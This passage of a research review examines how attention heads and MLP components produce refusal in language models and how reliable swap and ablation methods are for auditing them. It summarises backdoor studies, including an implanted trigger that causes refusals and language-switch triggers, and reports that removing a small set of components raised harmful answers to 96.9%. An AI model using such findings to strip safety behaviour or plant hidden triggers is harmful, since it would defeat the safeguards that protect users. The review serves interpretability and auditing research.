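Reblitz-Richardson found a similar asymmetry in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, swapping in content from a harmful request raised the refusal measure by 0.142 (95% interval 0.086 to 0.212), while swapping in content from a harmless request lowered it by only 0.014, with an interval that included zero. Removing harmful content did have a consistent effect at earlier layers, so Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is settled in Llama-3.1 before layer 16. If it is also settled early in Llama-3-8B, changing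 later detection heads may not reverse it.

The detection heads in Llama-3-8B can still influence written answers. *From Detection to Refusal* also doubled these heads' output on harmful requests with text appended to get past the model's refusal. An automated classifier judged 97% of Llama-3's responses safe, up from 72%. In Guanaco-7B, where the swaps had a large effect in both directions, the same change raised the share only from 6% to 8%.

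The size of the internal effect in the swap test poorly predicts how much these heads change what a model writes, although doubling a head's output is a different intervention from swapping it, and the models started from very different safety rates. The heads in Llama-3 may act through components other than the selected refusal heads, while something else may limit safe responses in Guanaco.

### How many components write the refusal signal

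Reblitz-Richardson asked which attention heads write the refusal signal in OLMo-3. The study took measurements at layer 16, on the last formatting token before the model's answer, and scored each head by how specifically its own output pointed in the refusal direction at that token.

The top head, L16.H23, accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. One of the top ten pushed against refusal. None of the ten read a clean signal of harm or of moral content, so none is an obvious detector.

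MLP blocks supplied 38% of the signal written at this point in OLMo-3 and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both shares are within the range Frank found for Qwen3-8B.

These figures come from attribution, so a head that starts the process but writes little in the refusal direction would receive a low score, as Frank's gate in Qwen3-8B did. The scores also stop at layer 16, so they don't cover later heads that might amplify the signal. OLMo-3 is an unusual test case because it refused at most about 17% of requests in a test where the user's intent gradually became more harmful.

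Reblitz-Richardson's swaps test what information the model uses to decide whether to refuse. This is a separate question, and the results do not show that swapping ten heads would transfer 45% of the model's tendency to refuse.

*SafeSeek*, an intervention study by Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), gives further evidence that refusal depends on more than attention heads. They used gradient descent to train a mask that switches each head or neuron on or off, to find small sets of components whose removal changed a safety behaviour while leaving other abilities largely intact. They then zeroed those components and examined the written answers.

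In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons together raised the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. Removing heads alone (8.89% of them) raised it to 60.2%, and removing neurons alone (0.32% of them) raised it to 96.1%. Yu and colleagues also count units in attention layers as neurons, so the last figure may not be purely an MLP effect. Still, removing attention heads seems to be neither the only way to disrupt refusal nor the most efficient one.

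Yu and colleagues also searched for a circuit that could refuse by itself. The one they found in Llama-3.1-8B kept 0.32% of heads, or about three, and 1.38% of neurons. It gave no harmful answers, but a model that produced only nonsense would also give none. They recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper, where one version of their method stopped a harmful behaviour but also reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from about 72% to zero. Counting coherent refusals and useful answers to harmless prompts would show whether the isolated circuit preserves refusal.

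### Where the heads are

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions a model cannot answer. The study uses 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in one set might ask for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a neighbour, the Library of Congress and the management office in the user's building. A model should decline the first two, for different reasons, and help with the others.

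The researchers studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. All six models refused and answered as intended on every set. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between refused prompts and their controls. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (identical directions would score 1).

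Because of this overlap, a head found using harmful requests may contribute to refusals in general and have nothing to do with detecting harm. Classifiers trained to distinguish unsafe requests from their controls also distinguished unanswerable questions from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on unanswerable questions reached only 58% to 63% on unsafe requests. An auditor could therefore include both kinds of refusal and check whether swapping the head affects them equally.

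Son and colleagues then searched the three models they had trained further for the heads that wrote most strongly along the direction common to both kinds of refusal. The top heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but ranged from 12% to 60% of the way through in Gemma. Zeroing the top five heads weakened the common signal more than zeroing random heads did, and swapping their refusal output into control prompts strengthened it more than doing the same with random heads.

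Frank's panel matches this for Qwen2.5-7B, where the head chosen by swaps is in layer 25 of 28, but not for Gemma-2-9B, where the chosen head is about 90% of the way through the model. However, Son and colleagues selected heads by their own contribution to a direction, whereas Frank selected them by their effect on the loss for a fixed answer. Extra refusal training could also have moved the strongest heads in Son and colleagues' models. It would therefore be premature to conclude that the refusal trigger is in different places in the Gemma and Llama families.

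Training methods may matter as much as model family. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal across post-training methods. It replaces the residual stream, one layer at a time, with its value from a harmless prompt. This can show which layers matter to refusal, but it cannot separate an upstream trigger from other components that contribute to the same stream.

### One head or many

Much of the apparent disagreement about the number of components comes from what each study measures:

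| Study | Components and method | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | One head, swap | Loss on a fixed answer | Necessity of 1.13% to 8.45% for the three main gates |
| *From Detection to Refusal* | Group of detection heads, swap | Refusal heads' contribution | 0.7% to 34.6% of the gap with neutral output in the harmful run |
| Reblitz-Richardson | All heads up to layer 16, attribution | Output in the refusal direction | 45% from ten heads, 80% from 67 |
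| Son and colleagues | Five heads, ablation and swap | Activity along a common refusal direction | Larger effect than random heads |

The percentages have different denominators. Suppose a swap closes 20% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and those heads account for 5% of the gap in loss. If the effects are additive and the swap affects loss only through those heads, it closes 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of the gap in loss. The 20% figure would look like strong evidence of a detection circuit, while the 1% figure would look like a weak effect.

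A small trigger could also produce a refusal signal that many heads write, because one upstream head could influence dozens of later ones. The OLMo-3 results therefore don't contradict Frank's proposed circuit, but they aren't evidence for its trigger.

The studies agree most that upstream heads can influence later refusal heads and that MLP components contribute substantially to refusal. Redundancy is also likely, since the Llama-2 heads could induce refusal but the model could refuse without them. The evidence for a single trigger is much weaker. It comes mainly from Frank's three models, and even in those the gate explains only a small part of the difference between prompts.

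### Swaps beyond refusal

Researchers have also used swaps to study backdoors, in which a trigger in the prompt activates a hidden behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch to French or German. The researchers averaged each head's output over prompts containing a real trigger, inserted this average into runs with a fake trigger, and measured how much the swap changed the log probability of the output.

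At all three sizes, only a small group of heads, all in the upper layers, had large effects, and many of them responded to the triggers in both languages. Results were noisier in the smallest model, and relevant and irrelevant heads were easier to tell apart in the 8-billion-parameter model. These results are some evidence that swaps remain useful in larger models. They do not show whether ablation fails there or whether the heads are necessary, because these swaps run only from the real trigger to the fake one.

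Yu and colleagues used ablation to test backdoors in models they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger phrase made the model refuse ordinary requests. Removing 0.42% of neurons reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to zero on the original type of prompt and to 0.4% on another dataset, while the model's mathematics score barely changed. A recently implanted backdoor may be easier to isolate than refusal, which developers usually train with many more kinds of examples.

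Both backdoor studies required examples of the trigger. They show how an auditor can investigate a known backdoor, but neither method would be enough to find one whose trigger she doesn't know.

Swaps can also test how a suggested answer sways a model, a form of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that favours one option. The researchers looked for "reader" heads, which attend to the suggested letter, and "writer" heads, which affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. For questions where the cue had changed the model's answer, they then replaced selected heads' outputs with those from the run without the cue.

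In Gemma-2-2B, swapping three early reader heads reversed 17 of 76 changes caused by suggested answers. Swapping three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10, so the readers' advantage was modest. When the researchers held the writer heads at their original values, the random swap reversed only 3. Even random heads in those layers thus seem to have much of their effect through the writers. An auditor who swaps a proposed trigger while freezing later heads should run the same test on random heads before treating a smaller effect as evidence of a special pathway.

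This outcome is easier to interpret than an internal refusal score because a reversal means the model selects a different answer. Researchers also don't have to decide whether an evasive reply counts as a refusal. But following a suggested answer letter is a narrow form of sycophancy, and the result may not extend to flattery in a long conversation.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers a useful design for group swaps, although introspection is not a safety behaviour. The researchers changed a model's internal activity and tested whether the model reported where the change had occurred. They trained a mask to select a fixed number of heads together, instead of choosing heads by their individual effects. The mask selected 32 heads in each of three models, which was between 2.8% and 4.2% of each model's heads.

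On new trials, inserting these heads' outputs from changed runs into unchanged ones made the models report a position more often. The reverse swap made them report more often that nothing had happened. The researchers call these heads "gate heads", but they selected a separate group for each direction, so the heads that can switch a report on may not be the ones that can switch it off. A refusal audit could use the same design to search for one group that induces refusal and another that prevents it, then check how much they overlap.

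All of these studies use models with public weights, because a swap requires access to internal activations. Developers have the same access to their own unreleased models, but none of the studies examines whether developers use swaps to audit them before release.

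## How far swap and ablation results can be trusted

An auditor can choose good prompts, use enough of them and run every intervention correctly, and still draw the wrong conclusion. The results may repeat almost perfectly but identify the wrong components, or they may depend on an internal state that the model never reaches on a real prompt.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

In Frank's bootstrap test of the directional intervention, the ranking barely changed with the prompts. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) examined whether a stable ranking is also correct in *Faithfulness to Refusal*.

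They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in five language models. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, so setting the row to zero makes that number zero too. Some of their ranking methods use only weights and activations, such as mean activation, which ranks rows by the average size of their outputs. Two others, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), trace the model's output back through the network to estimate what each row contributes.

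For each method, Eswar and colleagues removed the 30% of rows that it ranked least important. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which should stay low if those rows really are dispensable. To measure stability, they compared each method's scores from eight text samples with its scores from 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Ranking method | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity after removal |
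|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weights and activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable methods did by far the most damage. Removing the rows that mean activation marked as dispensable left Llama-3.1-8B with a slightly worse perplexity than a model that gives every token the same probability. Such a model would have a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of Llama's vocabulary. The average size of a row's output is presumably easy to estimate from a few samples, but a row with small outputs can still be essential.

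Frank's directional intervention is a causal test, unlike mean activation, so his rankings have support beyond their stability. But the stability shows only that the same heads keep responding to the same intervention, not that the intervention measures the right thing.

Eswar and colleagues also removed rows to make models refuse more. They looked for rows that promoted compliance with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones, while avoiding rows that mattered for ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing rows chosen by integrated gradients, LRP or the two combined raised refusals of hate- and crime-related requests to between 82% and 95%, while refusals of the matched harmless requests stayed at 8% or below. Removing rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusals of hate-related requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

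A ranking might succeed here only because it picks the right layers. To check, Eswar and colleagues used layer-matched controls, in which they removed the same number of rows from each layer but chose the rows at random. They ran three such controls for each category of request, using the rows chosen by LRP as the comparison:

| Category | Refusals with chosen rows removed | Refusals with random rows removed (average) |
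|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of layers cannot explain these differences. For hate, though, the difference overstates how much the edit increased refusals, because the unmodified model already refused 48.8% of the requests and random removal lowered that rate.

The edits were also less selective than they appeared from the results on matched prompts. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For the medical and legal categories, the researchers had to remove about 10% of rows, after which the model could no longer solve any problems on a mathematics test. They ran the layer-matched controls on only one model, with one ranking method.

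### Different components can produce the same behaviour

Integrated gradients and LRP selected largely different rows for the refusal edits. In all four models tested, the Jaccard index between their top 1% of rows was only 3% to 6%, meaning that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows on one list were also on the other. Removing either set still made the models refuse.

Eswar and colleagues therefore call each set sufficient, meaning that removing its rows produces refusal, but do not claim that it is necessary or unique. A researcher who used only LRP would have found a set of rows that passed a strict control and could easily have called it the mechanism of refusal. Another researcher using integrated gradients could have made the same claim about an almost entirely different set. Sufficiency means something different in a swap test, but the same caution applies.

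An edit can make a model refuse without showing how it normally refuses. There may be many ways to disrupt compliance, and the unmodified model may use none of them. Swaps have an advantage because they insert activations that the model produced while processing a prompt. They still don't rule out other routes to refusal. For example, six heads in Llama-2 could induce refusal but weren't needed for it.

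### When methods disagree

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that a circuit's score can depend on small details of the ablation. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined how closely the heads in an extracted circuit match those that matter most when a researcher intervenes on each head individually.

In one experiment, researchers trained two transformers, each with 1,024 attention heads, to predict the next step in short logical proofs. One model was dense, meaning it could use all its weights, while training forced 75% of the other model's weights to zero. For each of nine proof tasks, the researchers extracted circuits and picked the ten heads with the most circuit connections running through them, giving 90 selections per model. They then intervened on every head separately, by mean ablation and by swapping in its activation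 from another prompt of the same length, and listed the 100 heads with the largest effects for each task.

| Selected heads among the top 100 | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| By mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| By swap | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |
| Expected by chance | about 9 of 90 | about 9 of 90 |

The selected heads were 3.5 to 5.2 times as likely as random heads to be in the top 100, but roughly half to two-thirds fell outside it. The chance figure may be too low because it is based on selections spread evenly across the model, but the selected heads were concentrated in particular layers. Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate, since a head that matters only in combination with others can belong to a circuit yet have little effect by itself.

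By these counts, swaps were no better than mean ablation at picking out the circuit's heads. This is weak evidence about swaps in general, because the extracted circuit isn't known to be correct. The counts also don't show how often the two methods picked the same heads, and these small models have no safety behaviour to test.

A choice as minor as how to break ties can change whether two models appear to share a circuit. Sheng and Fu compared the ten selected heads in the dense model with those in the sparse one. Many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models and gave an average Jaccard index of 0.666. Breaking ties at random reduced the index to 0.028.

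Ranking the heads by their measured effects gave an index of only 0.006 for both ablation and swaps, which corresponds to one shared head in one of the nine tasks. The models may still work the same way, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and two models could carry out the same computation in heads with different numbers. To show that models share a circuit, as Frank once claimed his 12 models did, a researcher has to compare what the heads do.

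*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) found a more serious mismatch between a statistical signal and a causal effect. Xu grouped attention heads that tended to focus on the same examples, zeroed each group, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. The groups passed this test in two dense models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. For example, zeroing one group of ten heads in OLMo 1B raised the loss on natural text by 1.44 nats, while zeroing each of the five random groups lowered it slightly.

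The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, called experts. On natural text, Xu found no clear groups of heads until he sorted the examples by the experts they used. The grouping signal was then 3.05 standard deviations above that for random divisions of the examples. The 22 heads in the most promising group did act together, but zeroing them improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 nats on the examples used to find the group and by 1.25 nats on the others.

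Different measures of the same ablation can disagree too. When Xu zeroed nine heads in Pythia 1B, the score of the correct next token fell by 3.00 on average, but the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. He suggests that later components largely made up for the missing heads, and considers the correct token's score more reliable than the loss. The definition of the loss suggests another explanation:

loss = log(sum of exp(score) over all tokens) − score of the correct token

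If the second term falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The other tokens' scores, taken together, therefore fell almost as much as the correct token's, and lowering every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The ablation did some damage, as accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but far less than the drop in the raw score suggests.

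Xu reports some effects of more than 50 standard deviations, but estimates each standard deviation from five random groups. Even if the chosen group were no different from the random groups, it would have a one-in-six chance of showing the most damage.

He also followed the models through training and found that a head's attention pattern is an unreliable guide to its function. Heads that came to attend to the first token began to matter about two billion training tokens before they showed that pattern. At one stage, heads that attended sharply to the previous token had no measurable effect. So Frank's gate in Qwen3-8B attending to the politically sensitive word is weak evidence of what the gate does.

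### States the model never produces

A swap inserts activations from a real run, but their combination with the model's other activations may be new. Suppose two heads both output 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones. Swapping the first head's output from a harmful prompt into a harmless run gives the pair (1, 0), which no prompt produces. Later components never received that pair during training, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works.

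Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that states outside a layer's natural activations are almost unavoidable if researchers swap individual coordinates often enough. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Swaps avoid this only if the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes, because then any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

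A head swap replaces a block of coordinates in a layer, so the same reasoning should apply. The researchers did not measure whether swapping whole heads produces unnatural states, but they found such states with three other methods, including distributed alignment search.

Such a state is harmless if later components ignore whatever is unusual about it. The danger is that it may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has three units:

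u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network classifies the input as A if the three units add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. It has only four natural states. The last two rows of this table show states that an intervention creates:

| State | x₁ to x₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
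| Natural A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B case 1 plus the average A−B difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A case 2 with x₁ from A case 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the fifth row, Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the A and B states to a B state. The network now answers A, but only because of u₃, a hidden unit that is zero in every natural state, so the result doesn't confirm that the difference captures what makes an input A. The last row, which is not in their paper, shows that an ordinary swap can also activate u₃.

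The effect of an unnatural state may also depend on context. In an extended version of this network, the altered state gives the expected answer in some contexts but a third answer in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states and repeating the test in varied contexts. They also add a penalty to distributed alignment search to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The penalty doesn't help with a single-head swap, which has no learned direction to adjust.

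The library *reward-lens* offers a warning system instead. It records each component's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to them and flags any patched activation whose distance from the average exceeds 2:

distance = √((a − average)ᵀ × inverse covariance × (a − average))

This threshold seems far too low for an attention head. If a head's output has 128 numbers and follows a normal distribution, the average squared distance of its ordinary activations is 128, so a typical distance is about 11. For a head swap, the check also tests the wrong activation, because the head's new activation comes from a real prompt and should look ordinary. An auditor would do better to check activations in later layers and set the threshold using ordinary prompts not used to fit the distribution.

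*reward-lens* treats an unusual activation as harmful if the patch has a large enough effect, but a large effect does not by itself show that a hidden pathway caused it. Grant and colleagues showed that unnatural states are common and can mislead, but did not estimate how often they mislead. The library's documentation nonetheless credits them with showing that a substantial share of large patching effects are spurious.

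The same objection applies to zeroing a head or row, often more strongly. Eswar and colleagues reply that they compare removing the lowest-ranked rows with removing the same number of highest-ranked rows, so that any general disruption to the model cancels out. This works only if both removals cause about the same general disruption, which is doubtful if one set contains rows with much larger outputs. Their layer-matched controls are a better answer, since removing random rows at the same depths did not produce comparable refusal. A swap audit can include a similar control by swapping the same head between harmless prompts on different subjects. If those mixed states do not produce refusal, unfamiliarity alone is less likely to explain the effect on sensitive prompts.

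### Patching only part of a head

Interventions on a single direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the output as if it had changed a particular feature, when it actually activated a dormant pathway.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, *c* and *d*. The first, *c*, is 1 on sensitive prompts and 0 on controls, but no later component uses it. Later components use *d* to promote refusal, but *d* is 0 on every prompt. The head's output is therefore (1, 0) on sensitive prompts and (0, 0) on controls, and the head plays no part in the model's normal refusals.

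A researcher now patches only the diagonal direction, q = (0.71, 0.71), from the sensitive run into the control run. The control output becomes (0.5, 0.5). Since *d* is now 0.5, the model moves towards refusal, and the researcher may conclude that the diagonal direction carries the refusal signal. Swapping the whole head would have given (1, 0), which correctly has no effect.

Frank's directional intervention could have this problem. With his strength of 5 and the same direction *q*, the head's output on a sensitive prompt would change from (1, 0) to (−1.5, −2.5). The large negative *d* could sharply reduce refusal, although zeroing or swapping the whole head would do nothing. No evidence shows that this happened in his models, and in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B the swaps confirmed the head that the directional intervention ranked first. But the possibility is a reason not to rely on a directional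 effect that a whole-head intervention has not confirmed.

Makelov and colleagues explore what further evidence would show that a subspace is the right one, rather than rejecting subspace patching. In 2024 several researchers who work on distributed alignment search, including Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, published a reply disputing the illusion arguments. Grant and colleagues treat the dormant pathway as another unnatural state, because a direction that never varies on real inputs leaves its natural range as soon as a patch moves it.

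### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to match a network to an algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between them to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers who allow any reversible map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task.

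The network that adds three digits shows roughly why. Suppose that it computes a + b first and then adds *c*, but a researcher wants to show that it computes T = b + c first and then adds *a*. She can make the evidence fit as follows:

1. If every input leaves a different activation at some layer, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently complex map can then work like a lookup table that gives the value of *T* for each activation, even if the network never computes *T*.
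2. The researcher takes 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. Her algorithm predicts that swapping *T* will give 1 + 11 = 12.
3. If some activation at that layer makes the network output 12, such as the one for 3, 4, 5, the map can turn the swapped values into that activation.
4. The network outputs 12. By arranging the map in this way for every pair, the researcher gets perfect accuracy.

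The researcher is attributing the map's computation to the network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network already solves the task. It also requires a countable set of possible inputs and enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used sentences like those about Mary and John, and an algorithm whose internal variable records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swaps matched this algorithm perfectly even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, rotations fitted the third layer much less well than earlier layers. This difference vanished with a more flexible map, so it may not show where the network stores its variables.

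The perfect match in language models did not hold when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, though the theorem gives no guarantee either way. As the largest model learned the task, the scores for rotations followed its ability more closely, but even these were sometimes higher than the model's own score.

Swapping a fixed head largely avoids this objection because the auditor copies the head's output unchanged from one run to another. She trains no map that could contain a lookup table, so any change in the outcome comes from the network's own weights. The closest equivalent in Sutter and colleagues' terms is the identity map, the least flexible of the three kinds they tested. The auditor still chooses which head to report, which creates selection bias, but choosing among 1,152 heads gives her far less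 freedom than training a second network.

Swapping a fixed head is simple, but it can miss information spread over several heads, as whole-unit swaps did in the network that computed "p and q". It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because several other heads might pass the same test.

### Models with known circuits

These problems would be easier to judge in a model with a known circuit, where researchers could count how often swaps and ablation found the right heads, missed them or selected the wrong ones. Sheng and Fu mention three resources that make such checks easier: Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers; InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers; and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

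Sheng and Fu's proof tasks only partly show how far swap and ablation results can be trusted. The researchers know the rules of each proof, so they can test whether an ablation damages the right task, but they don't know which components the trained model uses to apply those rules. In the sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, they removed components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in those for its simpler steps. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the simple steps stayed at 99.5% or above. In each of the three other models they tested, the same kind of ablation had no effect on at least one combined task.

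The refusal studies described so far examined circuits that nobody knew in advance, so they cannot provide an error rate for swaps or ablation. The implanted backdoors that Yu and colleagues studied come closer, because the researchers knew the trigger and the behaviour, but not which components connected the two after training.

Eswar and colleagues' edited models might offer another partial test. Any new refusal in an edited model must result from the rows they removed, and they know which rows those are. An auditor who didn't know could try to locate the change by comparing the edited and original models. This would test whether her method can find an edit, which may be easier than finding a circuit that developed during training.

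A more demanding test would plant a refusal circuit in a large model, with a known gate and known amplifiers. The circuit should include backup heads and heads whose output never changes, since the toy circuits described earlier show that ablation and swaps fail in different cases. The test would favour swaps, however, if researchers planted the circuit by training the model until swaps at a chosen head had the intended effect.
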